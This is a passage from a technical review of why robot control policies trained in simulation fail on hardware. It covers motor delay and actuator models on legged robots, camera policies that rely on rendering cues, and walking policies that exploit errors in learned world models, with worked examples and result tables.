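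Engineers express the effect of a delay as an angle, with a full swing counted as 360 degrees. A delay of $\tau$ seconds makes the response to a swing of $\omega$ radians per second lag by $\omega\tau$ radians. At 5 swings a second, a 20-millisecond delay causes a lag of 0.63 radians, or about 36 degrees. Every feedback loop of this kind has a crossover frequency, at which a disturbance comes back around the loop at its original size. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take at that frequency before the disturbance keeps itself going. A delay uses up $\omega\tau$ of this margin, where $\omega$ is the crossover frequency.

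For example, take a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² and a damping of 2 N·m·s/rad, and vary only the stiffness:

| Stiffness (N·m/rad) | Crossover frequency | Phase margin without delay | Longest delay before oscillation grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.0 Hz | 52° | 36 ms |
| 80 | 5.1 Hz | 39° | 21 ms |
| 160 | 6.8 Hz | 28° | 11 ms |

With 20 milliseconds of delay, the middle joint has only 2 degrees of phase margin, and the stiffest one oscillates out of control. With instant feedback, all three joints are stable, and so is one a hundred times stiffer, if the time step is short enough. The same calculation applies to the slower loop in which a policy reads the body's tilt and moves the legs to correct it. In a simulator without delay, nothing discourages a policy from reacting hard and fast.

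### Minitaur

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Sim-to-Real* with Minitaur, the four-legged robot on which Iscen and colleagues later saw slipping feet. Its eight motors drive the legs without gears. A small computer controls the motors, and a larger one runs the policy 150 to 200 times a second. The researchers measured the delay by sending a motor a voltage spike one time step long and timing how soon the sensors reported movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds in the motor loop and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds in the policy's loop. At 5 Hz, those delays are phase lags of about 5 degrees and 27 to 34 degrees.

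Their simulator, PyBullet, had neither delay. With its default motors, the physics engine also chose each torque so that the joint's position and speed would satisfy the controller's equation at the end of the time step, whereas a real controller has only the latest reading. The simulated motors could therefore stay stable at high gains that made real ones oscillate.

Tan and colleagues replaced these motors with a standard model of an electric motor:

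$$T = K_t I, \qquad I = \frac{V - K_t\,\dot q}{R}$$

Here $V$ is the voltage applied to the motor, $I$ is the current, $R$ is the electrical resistance, $\dot q$ is the turning speed and $K_t$ is a constant from the manufacturer. This model still overestimated the torque at high current, because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. As a result, the real robot often sank to its feet or could not lift them under controllers that worked in simulation. The researchers replaced the linear relation between current and torque with a nonlinear one. To simulate latency, they stored past observations and gave the policy an observation delayed by the latency, interpolating between time steps.

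Training in the original simulator produced a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. Training from scratch in the corrected simulator produced a gallop that reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. A trot built on a leg rhythm that the researchers supplied reached 0.50 in simulation and 0.60 on the robot.

Tan and colleagues also compared three ways of training the trot: in the original simulator, in the original simulator with random shoves, and in the corrected simulator with shoves. For each, they trained 100 controllers, picked the three that scored best in simulation, and ran each one three times on the robot. All the chosen controllers did well in simulation, but only those from the corrected simulator did comparably well on hardware. They add that controllers failed on the robot if the simulator lacked either the motor model or the latency, though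 they give no scores for that test.

This is good evidence that the simulator's errors caused the failures, but it doesn't show a simulator exploit. The original simulator made the robot slower, perhaps because its motors were overdamped, so the policies did not gain speed that a real robot lacked. Picking the best three of 100 by simulated score may also have favoured controllers that fitted the simulator too closely. Similarly, controllers with 12 sensor inputs scored higher in simulation than those with four, but lower on the robot.

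Yu, Liu and Turk reproduced the motor error entirely in simulation in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018). They trained a Minitaur policy with the straight-line motor model, ran it with the more accurate one, and saw the robot sink in the same way. Only the motor model had changed, so it was enough to cause the sinking. Domain randomization did not prevent it. The training varied the same physical quantities as Tan and colleagues had, which did not include the shape of the curve between current and torque.

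### ANYmal and its learned motor model

A few equations can describe Minitaur's motors. But ANYmal, a 32-kilogram four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, drives each joint through gears and a spring. A position command passes through three controllers before it becomes a voltage, and the torque reaches the leg only when the spring has stretched.

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared walking policies trained with three models of these motors, keeping the rest of the training the same. The first model assumed ideal motors with no delay. The second ran the motors' actual control code with measured physical properties, and its latency, damping and friction were tuned by hand for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. The limbs shook violently, which Hwangbo and colleagues attributed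 to delays that the models had probably not captured. The spring makes those delays hard to tune by hand, because its response time depends on the size of the movement.

The third was a learned motor model, the kind of neural network that Hu and colleagues later put in place of the Saturn Lite's simulated motors. The researchers trained it as follows:

1. The robot moved its feet in waves 5 to 10 centimetres high, at 1 to 25 cycles per second, while people pushed it about. Four minutes were enough to collect more than a million samples, because all 12 joints recorded at once, 400 times a second.
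2. For each sample, the network received the joint's position error and speed at that moment, 10 milliseconds earlier and 20 milliseconds earlier.
3. It learned to predict the torque that the joint's sensor had measured.

The past readings let the network reproduce a lag without anyone having to specify how long it was. The recordings had to cover a wide range of frequencies. When they didn't, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally even during training. The network's average errors in torque were far smaller than those of the ideal model:

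| Test recordings | Ideal motor | Learned network |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of motion as the training data | 3.55 N·m | 0.74 N·m |
| The robot walking under its learned policies | 5.74 N·m | 0.97 N·m |

The policy trained with the network walked for five minutes on the real robot without failing. Another, trained for speed, reached 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2 for that robot. It used the motors' full torque and joint speed. The policies kept working for more than three months, even after the researchers fitted a drive with a spring three times stiffer.

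The ANYmal comparison is stronger evidence than the Minitaur one that the motor model caused the failure, since only the motor model changed and every policy ran on the robot. It does not separate the effect of delay from the effects of other things the network learned, such as friction and limits on how fast the torque can change. Hwangbo and colleagues also don't say that the failed policies moved in impossible ways in simulation.

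### Motor errors on later robots

The problem came back on a newer, heavier version of ANYmal. Rytz, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots*, used the same controller gains in simulation and on the 50-kilogram robot. The robot moved smoothly in simulation but was "extremely aggressive" in reality. The policy transferred after they added latency to training. They describe this as a preliminary experiment and give no measurements of the failed runs.

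A motor can also deliver less torque than the controller requests. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (Singh, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem on HRP-5P, a 105-kilogram humanoid. A policy trained with simulated motors that delivered exactly the requested torque swung the real legs so badly that the feet struck each other. The researchers then subtracted a random amount from each simulated torque, in proportion to the joint's speed. The new policy looked robust in simulation, but the real feet still collided. The robot walked properly only when the policy also received the measured motor current, which showed how much torque the motor had actually produced and let the policy respond to the error. It then covered several metres, turned, and crossed obstacles up to 2 centimetres high.

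Engineers still find large motor errors in standard simulations of popular robots. In *QuadVerse*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded commands from a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot weighing about 15 kilograms, in the simulator Isaac Gym. The simulated joint angles differed from the real ones by an average of 0.127 radians, or about 7 degrees. The researchers then used ten minutes of recordings to train a separate policy that adjusts the simulated commands to account for delay, friction and other motor effects. This cut the error to 0.043 radians. With a walking policy retrained using the adjustment, the real robot strayed 47% less from its intended path. The gain was smaller in a navigation test, where the robot reached its goal in 21 of 25 trials with the adjustment and 19 of 25 without it.

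### A cheap robot with 76 milliseconds of delay

These robots have short delays compared with hobby hardware. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) tested the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 robot with $8 motors. They commanded the motors to swing back and forth at 1 to 10 cycles per second and compared the commands with the measured positions. The motors lagged by a constant 76 milliseconds at up to 6 cycles per second, and they followed poorly above 3. At the 2.8 cycles per second of the robot's eventual gait, that delay is about 77 degrees of phase, more than any joint in the earlier example could lose.

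As part of the remedy, the researchers simulated motors with a random delay of 66 to 86 milliseconds. They also gave the policy a memory by using an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries information from one step to the next. A network without memory learned the task only when the training became gradually harder. A GRU and a transformer, which also had access to past observations, did not learn it within the training budget.

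The third part was to stop using the motors' readings on the robot. The motors report position but no usable speed, and a speed calculated from successive positions was so noisy that the policy did better without it. Instead, a small network for each joint predicted the motor's position from the commands it had received. The networks' errors were 0.003 to 0.03 radians, against 0.1 to 1.8 for the motor model used in training. Only 6 of the policy's 60 inputs came from real sensors, which measured the body's tilt and rotation. The robot walked forwards, backwards and sideways and turned on command, although it drifted slightly clockwise.

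The policy generated its own stepping rhythm. When Weddington and colleagues delayed its joint readings by a further 320 milliseconds in a test outside the robot, the rhythm held steady, whereas the commands of the network without memory shrank to a fraction of their size. The delay had little effect because the policy barely used its joint readings, which also meant it could not use them to correct a stumble. The study shows one way to handle a long delay, but it does not count falls or measure walking speeds on the robot. It also did not test a policy trained without delay, so it does not show how badly such a policy would have failed.

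### When reliance on perfect timing is an exploit

A comparison of two gaits comes closer to showing that a policy benefits from the lack of delay in its simulator. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for the Go2 to cross rough ground at a commanded speed. Two of them trained without added delay and had the same sensors and the same limits on torque, joint speed and tilt, but only one was penalized for the energy it used. That policy learned to trot and always kept at least one foot on the ground. The other learned to bound, with all four feet in the air for 22–26% of the time.

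The researchers then delayed the commands of both policies by 20 milliseconds in simulation, which is one step for a policy that runs 50 times a second. They also ran both on the real robot:

| Test | Bounding policy | Trotting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed error in simulation, no added delay | 0.17 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Speed error in simulation, 20 ms added | 0.47 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Robot on flat ground | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
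| Robot on an upward ramp and a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Robot on 10 and 20 cm steps and a downward ramp | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The bounding policy also got further on the hardest simulated terrain, so it was better by both measures until the delay was added. A bounding robot can do little to correct itself in the air, and a late command makes it land with its legs in the wrong place. In one simulated run with the delay, the robot tipped over after about five seconds.

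This case only partly fits the definition used for the jittering ant. The simulator's timing was wrong, and the bounding policy's advantage vanished when the researchers added a 20-millisecond delay. But that delay was a test value, not a measurement of the Go2's own delay. The bounding policy also landed harder than the trotting one and exceeded the robot's operating limits about 15% of the time on the two obstacle courses, so late commands may not be the only reason it failed there. Kordos and colleagues call the gait a "likely reason" for the poor transfer.

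Bounding also doesn't require an inaccurate simulator. ANYmal's fastest gait had long airborne phases too, and it worked on hardware because the policy had trained with realistic motors. If the Go2 policy were retrained with delay and still learned to bound, but with better-timed landings, the original policy would have been badly prepared rather than exploiting an error. The trotting policy is a reason to expect something like this, because it trained in the same simulator, with the same perfect timing, and did not bound. The missing energy penalty therefore explains the choice of gait better than the missing delay, though the lack of delay let the policy bound without learning to cope with late commands.

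Kordos and colleagues use the word "exploit" only for another of their policies, which kept the energy penalty but had no operating limits. It exceeded the real robot's limits in 53% of control steps, and they attribute its progress over rough ground to inaccuracies in the simulator. It still did not get as far over that ground as the bounding and trotting policies, and its speed error was 0.35 metres per second. They judged it unfit for hardware and report no runs on the robot.

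## Camera policies that depended on the renderer

The walking policies mostly sensed joint angles and body tilt. A policy that uses a camera also depends on the renderer, the part of the simulator that computes the camera's images. Rendered images differ from real ones in consistent ways, and a neural network can learn to use those differences. In one test, a navigation policy succeeded in 8 of 10 runs in a simulated copy of a home and in none of 10 in the real home.

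### How a network comes to rely on rendering

Rendered images contain several cues that a real camera doesn't supply:

- A simulated depth camera, which reports the distance to each point in view, draws perfectly sharp edges around objects. Real depth cameras compare what is visible from two slightly separated points, and they leave holes near edges that only one of the points can see.
- Rendered images have no noise unless an engineer adds it, so a network can read faint differences in colour or depth that a real sensor would blur.
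- The lighting often stays fixed throughout training, so the same shadow or shade of brown always marks the same object.
- Many simulated homes are 3D scans that software has stitched together from separate views. The seams and warped surfaces stay in the same places, where a policy could use them as landmarks.

A small example shows why training doesn't favour the object over the cue. Suppose a network estimates how far an object lies from the middle of a table, $y$, from two features of the image. One feature, $x_1$, comes from the object itself, and the other, $x_2$, comes from a rendering cue such as a shadow:

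$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

If both features give the exact position in every training image, the estimate equals $(w_1 + w_2)\,y$, so any two weights that add up to 1 give zero error. Simple training that starts with both weights at zero makes each weight one half. On the real robot, the cue is missing and $x_2$ is zero, so the network outputs half the true distance.

A network relies more on a cue in the rendered image, such as a shadow, when the cue shows an object's position more precisely than the object itself does. Suppose the position estimated from the object is off by 1 centimetre on average and the position estimated from the shadow by 0.5. For objects spread widely over the table, the most accurate weights are 0.2 for the object and 0.8 for the shadow. They give a training error of 0.45 centimetres, compared with 1 centimetre for a network that ignores the shadow. If the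 shadow is then missing, the network places an object that is 20 centimetres from the middle at 4 centimetres. Domain randomization works by making the cue less precise. If random lighting during training raises the shadow's error to 3 centimetres, the best weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the network places the same object at 18 centimetres when the shadow is missing.

### Early arm controllers

Researchers met this problem almost as soon as they trained arm controllers on rendered images. In *Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies*, Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2018) describe a 2015 controller trained on crude simulated images. Its performance fell dramatically when the simulated images were shifted slightly, given random noise or rescaled in colour. In 2016 another team pointed a real camera at the screen displaying the simulation, and the results were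 worse still. The arm was still simulated, so a change in physics could not explain the failure.

The 2018 project split the network in two. One part estimated the position of a blue block from the image, and the other used that position to choose joint speeds. The researchers adapted the first part with 93 labelled and 186 unlabelled real photographs, while the second learned only from simulated motion. A real Baxter arm then reached the block in 97.8% of trials.

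### Searching for furniture in real homes

The most thorough comparison comes from Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*. A wheeled robot called Stretch had to find an object such as a couch or toilet in a home it had never seen. It succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the object, using at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. The researchers tested three methods:

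- The classical method builds a map from the depth camera, marks recognised objects on it, and explores the nearest unknown area until the goal appears.
- The modular method uses the same map and route planner, but a learned policy chooses where to explore, based on where such objects tend to be.
- The end-to-end method uses one neural network to turn images directly into movements. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in Habitat, followed by 150 million steps of reinforcement learning.

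A policy can fail in a new home because the home is different or because the images are real. To separate these effects, Gervet and colleagues scanned one real home with the type of camera that had produced the scans in the standard simulated benchmark. They then ran ten episodes in the scan and the same ten in the home. If $S$ is the success rate, the total drop splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{benchmark}} - S_{\text{real}} = (S_{\text{benchmark}} - S_{\text{replica}}) + (S_{\text{replica}} - S_{\text{real}})$$

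The first part measures the effect of changing the home. The second measures the effect of going from simulation to reality, including differences in movement as well as in images. The researchers also corrected the end-to-end method step by step, with each correction added to the ones before it:

| Method | Simulated benchmark | Simulated replica | Real home | SRCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, original design | 77% | 80% | 0% | 0.20 |
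| + trained with the robot's camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% | 0.30 |
| + object recognition trained on real photographs | 61% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| + no reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% | 0.70 |

The original end-to-end policy scored 3 points higher in the replica than in the benchmark, so changing the home made almost no difference. In the real home, it scored 80 points lower than in the replica. Each correction lowered the simulated score, and the version that did worst in simulation did best in reality. SRCC, which measures how well simulated scores predict real ones, rose from 0.20 to 0.60.

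The differences between these figures could be due to chance. The original design tied for last in the real home, only three successes behind the best version. If three successes fell at random among the 20 runs, all three would go to the same version about one time in five.

Gervet and colleagues describe the SRCC column as a Pearson correlation between the outcomes of individual runs, but that correlation is undefined for a policy that fails every real run, as two of these did. The values reported for those two, 0.20 and 0.30, match the share of runs that ended the same way in the replica and the real home (2 and 3 out of 10). If the column reports that share, its values rose partly because the later versions failed more often in simulation.

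The larger test is more convincing. Across 60 runs in six homes, the modular method succeeded in 90%, the classical method in 80% and the best end-to-end version in 23%. The paper summarises the end-to-end result as a drop from 77% to 23%, but the 77% is for the original design. The version that scored 23% in the homes had scored 48% in the benchmark.

Gervet and colleagues also tested the images without moving a robot, by measuring how accurately a segmentation model labelled the pixels belonging to each object, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones, while a model trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. This is strong evidence that rendering affected recognition, but it doesn't account for the whole navigation failure. The corrected policies still received raw colour and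 depth images, and the researchers did not test an end-to-end policy that saw only object labels. Some failed runs also ended in too many collisions, which errors in movement could have caused.

### Why the modular method transferred

The learned policy in the modular method received a map seen from above instead of images. The map was divided into 5-centimetre squares and recorded obstacles, explored areas and object categories. A couch looks much the same on this map whether the images came from a renderer or a camera, so the policy had no rendering cues to learn. Only a segmentation model, trained on real photographs, had to interpret colour images, and an ordinary planning algorithm chose the route.

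This also explains why the modular method did better in reality than in simulation. It failed in 18.6% of benchmark episodes, and more than half of those failures happened because its segmentation model misidentified rendered objects, some of which scanning had made unrecognisable. No real run failed for that reason. Depth camera errors caused five of the six real failures. Noise sometimes made a doorway appear blocked on the map, and a mirror once made a second bed appear.

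Another way to remove the camera's influence is to convert its readings into 3D points measured from the robot's base. Lobos-Tsunekawa and Harada (2020), in *Point Cloud Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a policy trained on such points still worked well when they changed the simulated robot's configuration, while one trained on images failed completely.

In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a highly realistic simulated copy of a mock apartment in which a two-armed robot collected rubbish. A trained policy succeeded in about 40% of simulated runs but in none of 26 real ones. When a person chose each action, the real robot succeeded in about 22% of 27 runs, so its movements and grasps accounted for some of the failures but not all. The researchers attribute 44% of the trained policy's errors in the real apartment to differences between the simulated and real images.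 They name the real camera's poor handling of bright and dark areas and the tables' wood texture and shine, but they did not correct these one at a time to measure their effects.

### Depth cameras

Engineers often choose depth cameras because depth images contain no colours or textures for the renderer to get wrong. But their clean edges and missing noise can mislead a network too. Pashevich, Strudel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Augment Synthetic Images for Sim2Real Policy Transfer*, trained a network to locate a cube in simulated depth images and tested it on images from a real Kinect camera. The average error rose from 0.63 centimetres to 6.52, which is more than the width of the cubes their robot handled. They then altered the simulated training images in various ways and trained the network again each time:

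| Change to the training images | Error on simulated images | Error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 cm | 6.52 cm |
| Slight noise on every pixel | 0.68 cm | 3.60 cm |
| A few pixels set to the maximum value | 0.72 cm | 2.42 cm |
| Thin strips removed along object edges | 0.88 cm | 2.06 cm |
| Table or walls erased | 0.64 cm | 1.93 cm |
| Random rectangles painted over | 1.19 cm | 1.86 cm |
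| Best sequence of eight changes | 1.31 cm | 1.09 cm |

A search program found the best sequence by trying many combinations and checking the network's error on recorded real images. The choice of sequence mattered, since a random sequence of eight changes left the error on real images at 5.77 centimetres.

The researchers then used the best sequence of image changes to train policies for a real arm, which tried each task 20 times. Without changes to the training images, the arm picked up a cube 3 times, stacked two cubes once and never placed a cup on a plate. With the changes, it succeeded 19, 18 and 15 times. The robot and tasks stayed the same, so this is a good test of the link between the images and the failures.

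Newer depth cameras cause similar problems. In *RealD2iff* (2025), a cube-stacking policy trained on clean simulated depth succeeded in 25% of real attempts. Adding simple random noise in training raised this to 52%, and Perlin noise, which is smoother and patchier, raised it to 58%. The humanoid in *VisualMimic* (2025) moved unstably on hardware unless its training images had random patches blanked out, each covering up to a quarter of the view.

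Training with unsuitable noise can make a policy perform worse. When Gervet and colleagues trained their end-to-end policy with Habitat's built-in depth noise, the policy did worse on the real robot. They suspect that the noise did not match their camera's.

### Randomized and photorealistic images

Engineers can vary the rendered images until the cues become unreliable, or they can make the images realistic enough to remove the cues. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, compared these approaches in more than 10,000 real trials. They used a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They trained it only in simulation and varied one feature of the scene at a time. Averaged over their five tasks, the success rates were:

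| What varied during training | Unfamiliar simulated scenes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background textures | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Varying the table height helped much more than varying the lighting or textures. With one fixed camera and a table that never moves, the network can probably infer an object's distance from its position in the image alone. This shortcut would exist even with a perfect renderer, so it results from too little variety in training rather than a rendering error.

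Changing the background in every frame, instead of once per episode, raised the average real-world success rate from 15% to 21%. Jin and colleagues think this kept the model from adapting to a fixed scene. Changing the lighting in every frame made almost no difference.

The researchers also trained policies with three levels of rendering quality. Better rendering improved performance on the real robot, but going beyond the middle level, which already simulated individual rays of light, added little. More accurate physics helped less than more realistic images.

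Many recent systems get realistic images from Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of coloured, blurry blobs fitted to photographs. In *GASE* (2026), robots trained in such scenes succeeded in more than 60% of real attempts, within 10 percentage points of robots trained on real data. Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of rendering in *X-SIM* to train a robot arm without human-guided robot demonstrations. They found that differences between real and simulated images could still limit performance, so they replayed real runs in the simulator and trained the vision part of the policy to treat each real image and its simulated copy alike.

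In one test in *RoboRender* (2026), policies trained on plain simulated images succeeded in 48% of real attempts, compared with 70% for policies trained on randomized images and 80% for those trained on photorealistic video that a generative model had made from the simulation. The policies trained on randomized images still failed on tasks that needed visual precision. *DemoFoundry* (2026) reports that adding 100 plain simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones hardly changed the average real-world success rate of either policy it tested. One went from 48.9% to 47.8%, and the other from 62.2% to 63.3%.

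### Finding the cue

Researchers usually diagnose dependence on a renderer by swapping the renderer. In *Habitat-GS*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained navigation policies in either ordinary scanned rooms or Gaussian-splat rooms and tested them in both. The policy trained on splats succeeded in 71% of episodes in new splat rooms and 53% in ordinary scans. The gap could reflect dependence on the renderer, but the two test sets contained different rooms, so the ordinary scans may have been harder to navigate. The policy trained on ordinary scans did about equally well in ordinary scans (59%) and splat rooms (61%). Rendering the same rooms both ways would settle the question.

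In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) studied a LoCoBot in a furnished French castle, both by adding noise and by examining which parts of an image influenced the policy. A policy trained in a scan of the building succeeded in every simulated episode but in only 73% of the real ones. Adding camera noise to the simulation mostly had little effect, whereas adding errors to the robot's movements lowered performance at least as much as the real castle did. The castle's thick carpets had made the robot's movements less accurate, so the drop came at least partly from movement, even though the policy used a camera. Another policy, first trained in many other scanned buildings, succeeded in 91% of real episodes in the castle and all of them in a modern office.

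Sadek and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that most affected the policy's choices. The policy responded strongly to cardboard boxes that blocked its path and much less to the same boxes when they stood to one side. Such a map can show that a policy is using a box, but not whether the policy would recognise a real box or relies on how the simulator draws boxes.

None of these experiments identified the exact cue that a policy had used. Pashevich and colleagues came closest, because they altered edges, noise and background separately. But each of the five single changes in the table reduced the error on real images by 45% to 71%, so their effects must overlap. Even random rectangles, which resemble no particular sensor fault, helped as much as any other change. The researchers also retrained the network after every change, so they measured which training images produced a better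 network, not what the original network had relied on.

A more direct test would keep the original network and change only its input images. If removing thin strips along the edges of simulated objects raised the network's error from 0.63 centimetres to several centimetres, the network had depended on sharp edges. If the error barely changed, the researchers could rule out that cue and test the next one.

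## Policies that exploited a learned simulator

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained on recorded data to predict what happens next. Engineers can train a policy on its predictions. A physics engine or renderer follows rules that programmers wrote, but a learned simulator learns about gravity and solid floors only from the recordings, so it can make errors that a physics engine would not.

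Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe an early example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, using the video game Doom. Their agent had to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a network on them to imitate the game, and then trained the agent entirely inside that network. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that sometimes kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving.

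Adding randomness to the network's predictions made such tricks harder to find. With almost no randomness, agents survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of 2,100 in the imagined game, but only 193 in the real one, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. With a well-chosen amount of randomness, they survived for 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one. At the setting with almost no randomness, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn, and its low real score did not come from a learned exploit.

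### How a learned simulator goes wrong

A learned simulator for a walking robot predicts the robot's state one control step ahead from its recent states, such as its tilt, joint angles and speeds, and the commands sent to its joints. To simulate a longer run, the program feeds each prediction back in as input, so an error in one step affects all the later ones.

The simplest way to train the network is to compare each prediction with the next recorded state. *SuperTrack*, a Ubisoft paper on controlling animated characters, calls this approach naive. The network sees only correct inputs in training, so it never learns to handle its own errors. Alternatively, the network can predict several steps in a row from its own output and be trained on the errors at every step.

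Accuracy also depends on what the recordings contain. If a recorded robot leans by up to 5 degrees as it walks and always straightens up, the network might learn that a lean shrinks by a tenth at every step. This rule fits all the recordings, but for a lean of 60 degrees, it predicts that the robot will be within 6 degrees of upright after 22 steps, or less than half a second at 50 steps per second, when a real robot would fall over. Reinforcement learning tries many unusual movements, and it would keep one that tipped the robot far forward if the simulated robot gained speed and never fell. As Dharna and colleagues write, the blind spots of a learned model "effectively become new laws of physics" for the agent.

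### The Robotic World Model and its audit

In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies at ETH Zurich inside a learned simulator and ran them on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. The simulator was a neural network trained on 6 million simulated state transitions, each consisting of a state, a command and the state that followed. On real hardware, a policy trained this way and one trained in a conventional simulator both scored 0.90 at following speed commands.

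In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, examined the ANYmal D version using the code, the trained network and the one data file that the ETH team had released. Singh rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs, training losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. The data file held only 200 seconds of simulated walking, in ten 20-second episodes. The robot trotted on flat ground throughout, following about twenty different speed commands.

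Singh trained most of the rebuilt simulators on eight of the ten episodes, a total of 7,991 transitions, or 0.13% as many as the ETH team had used. The network took the last 32 states and commands as input and was trained to predict eight steps ahead, using its own predictions as input for the later steps. To test it, Singh gave it the start of an unseen episode and the recorded commands, and had it predict up to 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds. The score was the average error over the 45 numbers that describe the robot's state, with each error divided by how much that number normally varies. The baseline was a prediction that the state would not change.

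Singh compared training a model on its own predictions with naive training, in which every input is a correct recorded state, in a larger set of runs that held out each episode once. The naively trained model was about 10% more accurate one step ahead, but its error was twice as large over 100 steps and five times as large over 368. After two seconds, its joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 for the model trained on its own predictions.

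The reason lies in how each network treats a small error. Singh measured a growth rate $\lambda$, so that an initial error $e_0$ becomes roughly

$$e(t) = e_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

after $t$ seconds. Networks trained one step ahead had a growth rate of about +0.61 per second, which makes an error 3.4 times as large after two seconds. Those trained eight steps ahead had a rate of −0.43, which shrinks it to 42% of its original size. The network released by the ETH team does not fit this account, since its growth rate was +0.70 and its errors were still low.

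### Policies that fell in all 80 episodes

Singh then trained policies inside three of the rebuilt simulators, using the ETH team's training code. Each update used 4,096 imagined robots and 100 imagined steps, or two seconds of walking. The policies did not use any other simulator during training.

The policies from the three rebuilds fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, or about one. When Singh ran the same policies in physics, they fell in all 80 episodes. A policy trained in the released simulator fell in only 10% of its physics episodes, although it had earned less imagined reward (2.1, compared with 3.8 to 5.1). The rewards aren't fully comparable, because only training in the released simulator subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions.

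"Physics" here means a conventional simulator, not the robot. The ETH team's recordings came from Isaac Lab, which needs a graphics processor that Singh did not have, so Singh built a model of ANYmal D in MuJoCo. It has a 57-kilogram body and motors with a 20-millisecond delay, which Singh fitted to the recorded torques. Before judging any new policy in this model, Singh tested the ETH team's own walking policy there. It fell in 1 of 80 episodes and followed its speed commands about as well as in the recordings. A policy can therefore walk well in the MuJoCo model, but the model is not exact. When Singh replayed recorded commands in it, the simulated motion after 100 steps was further from the recording than the no-change baseline was.

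The policies succeeded only inside the learned simulators, so they fit the definition of a simulator exploit fairly well. Singh identifies two main causes. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contains a fall, so the network had no example of one to learn from. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true states leading up to a real fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies had also moved far from the recordings, with imagined states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the ETH team's policy.

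The missing falls cannot be the whole explanation. The released simulator also missed all eight falls on which Singh tested it, yet it produced policies that could walk. The cases differ more clearly in how far the policies strayed from the recordings. The policy trained in the released simulator strayed only 1.9 times as far as the ETH team's policy. The training code also commanded many speeds that the recordings did not cover. Only 12.8% of the commands were near a recorded one, so many imagined robots had to move in ways that the network had not been trained on.

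### Attempts to repair the simulators

Singh tried three remedies, and none of them reliably improved the walking. One was to discourage the policy from entering unfamiliar states. The ETH team had already developed this method in a follow-up to its first paper. The network makes five predictions of the next state instead of one, and training uses the reduced reward

$$\tilde{r} = r - \beta u$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ measures how much the five predictions disagree, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. When Singh rebuilt the simulator with five predictions and the same small set of recordings, one policy stood still and another fell in every physics episode.

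Disagreement between the predictions is useful for ranking errors but a poor measure of their size. In the released simulator, its rank correlation with error over 100 steps was 0.90. But Singh had to multiply it by 6.6 to match the typical error at the first step and by 31 at the hundredth. A penalty weight that is right at the start of an imagined run is therefore nearly five times too small at the end.

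Singh next tried to fix the problem with more data, generating 6 million transitions in the MuJoCo model with the ETH team's policy, 22 policies from earlier experiments, and noisy or random movements. Many of the earlier policies fell often, so the data should have contained plenty of falls. The table compares the released simulator with two trained on these data. The last column shows how often the ETH team's policy, which walks well in MuJoCo, fell inside each learned simulator.

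| Simulator | Error over 1 step | Error over 100 steps | Error over 368 steps | Imagined falls of the ETH policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released by the ETH team | 0.122 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| Trained on 6 million transitions | 0.101 | 0.393 | 5.878 | 23% |
| Same data, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

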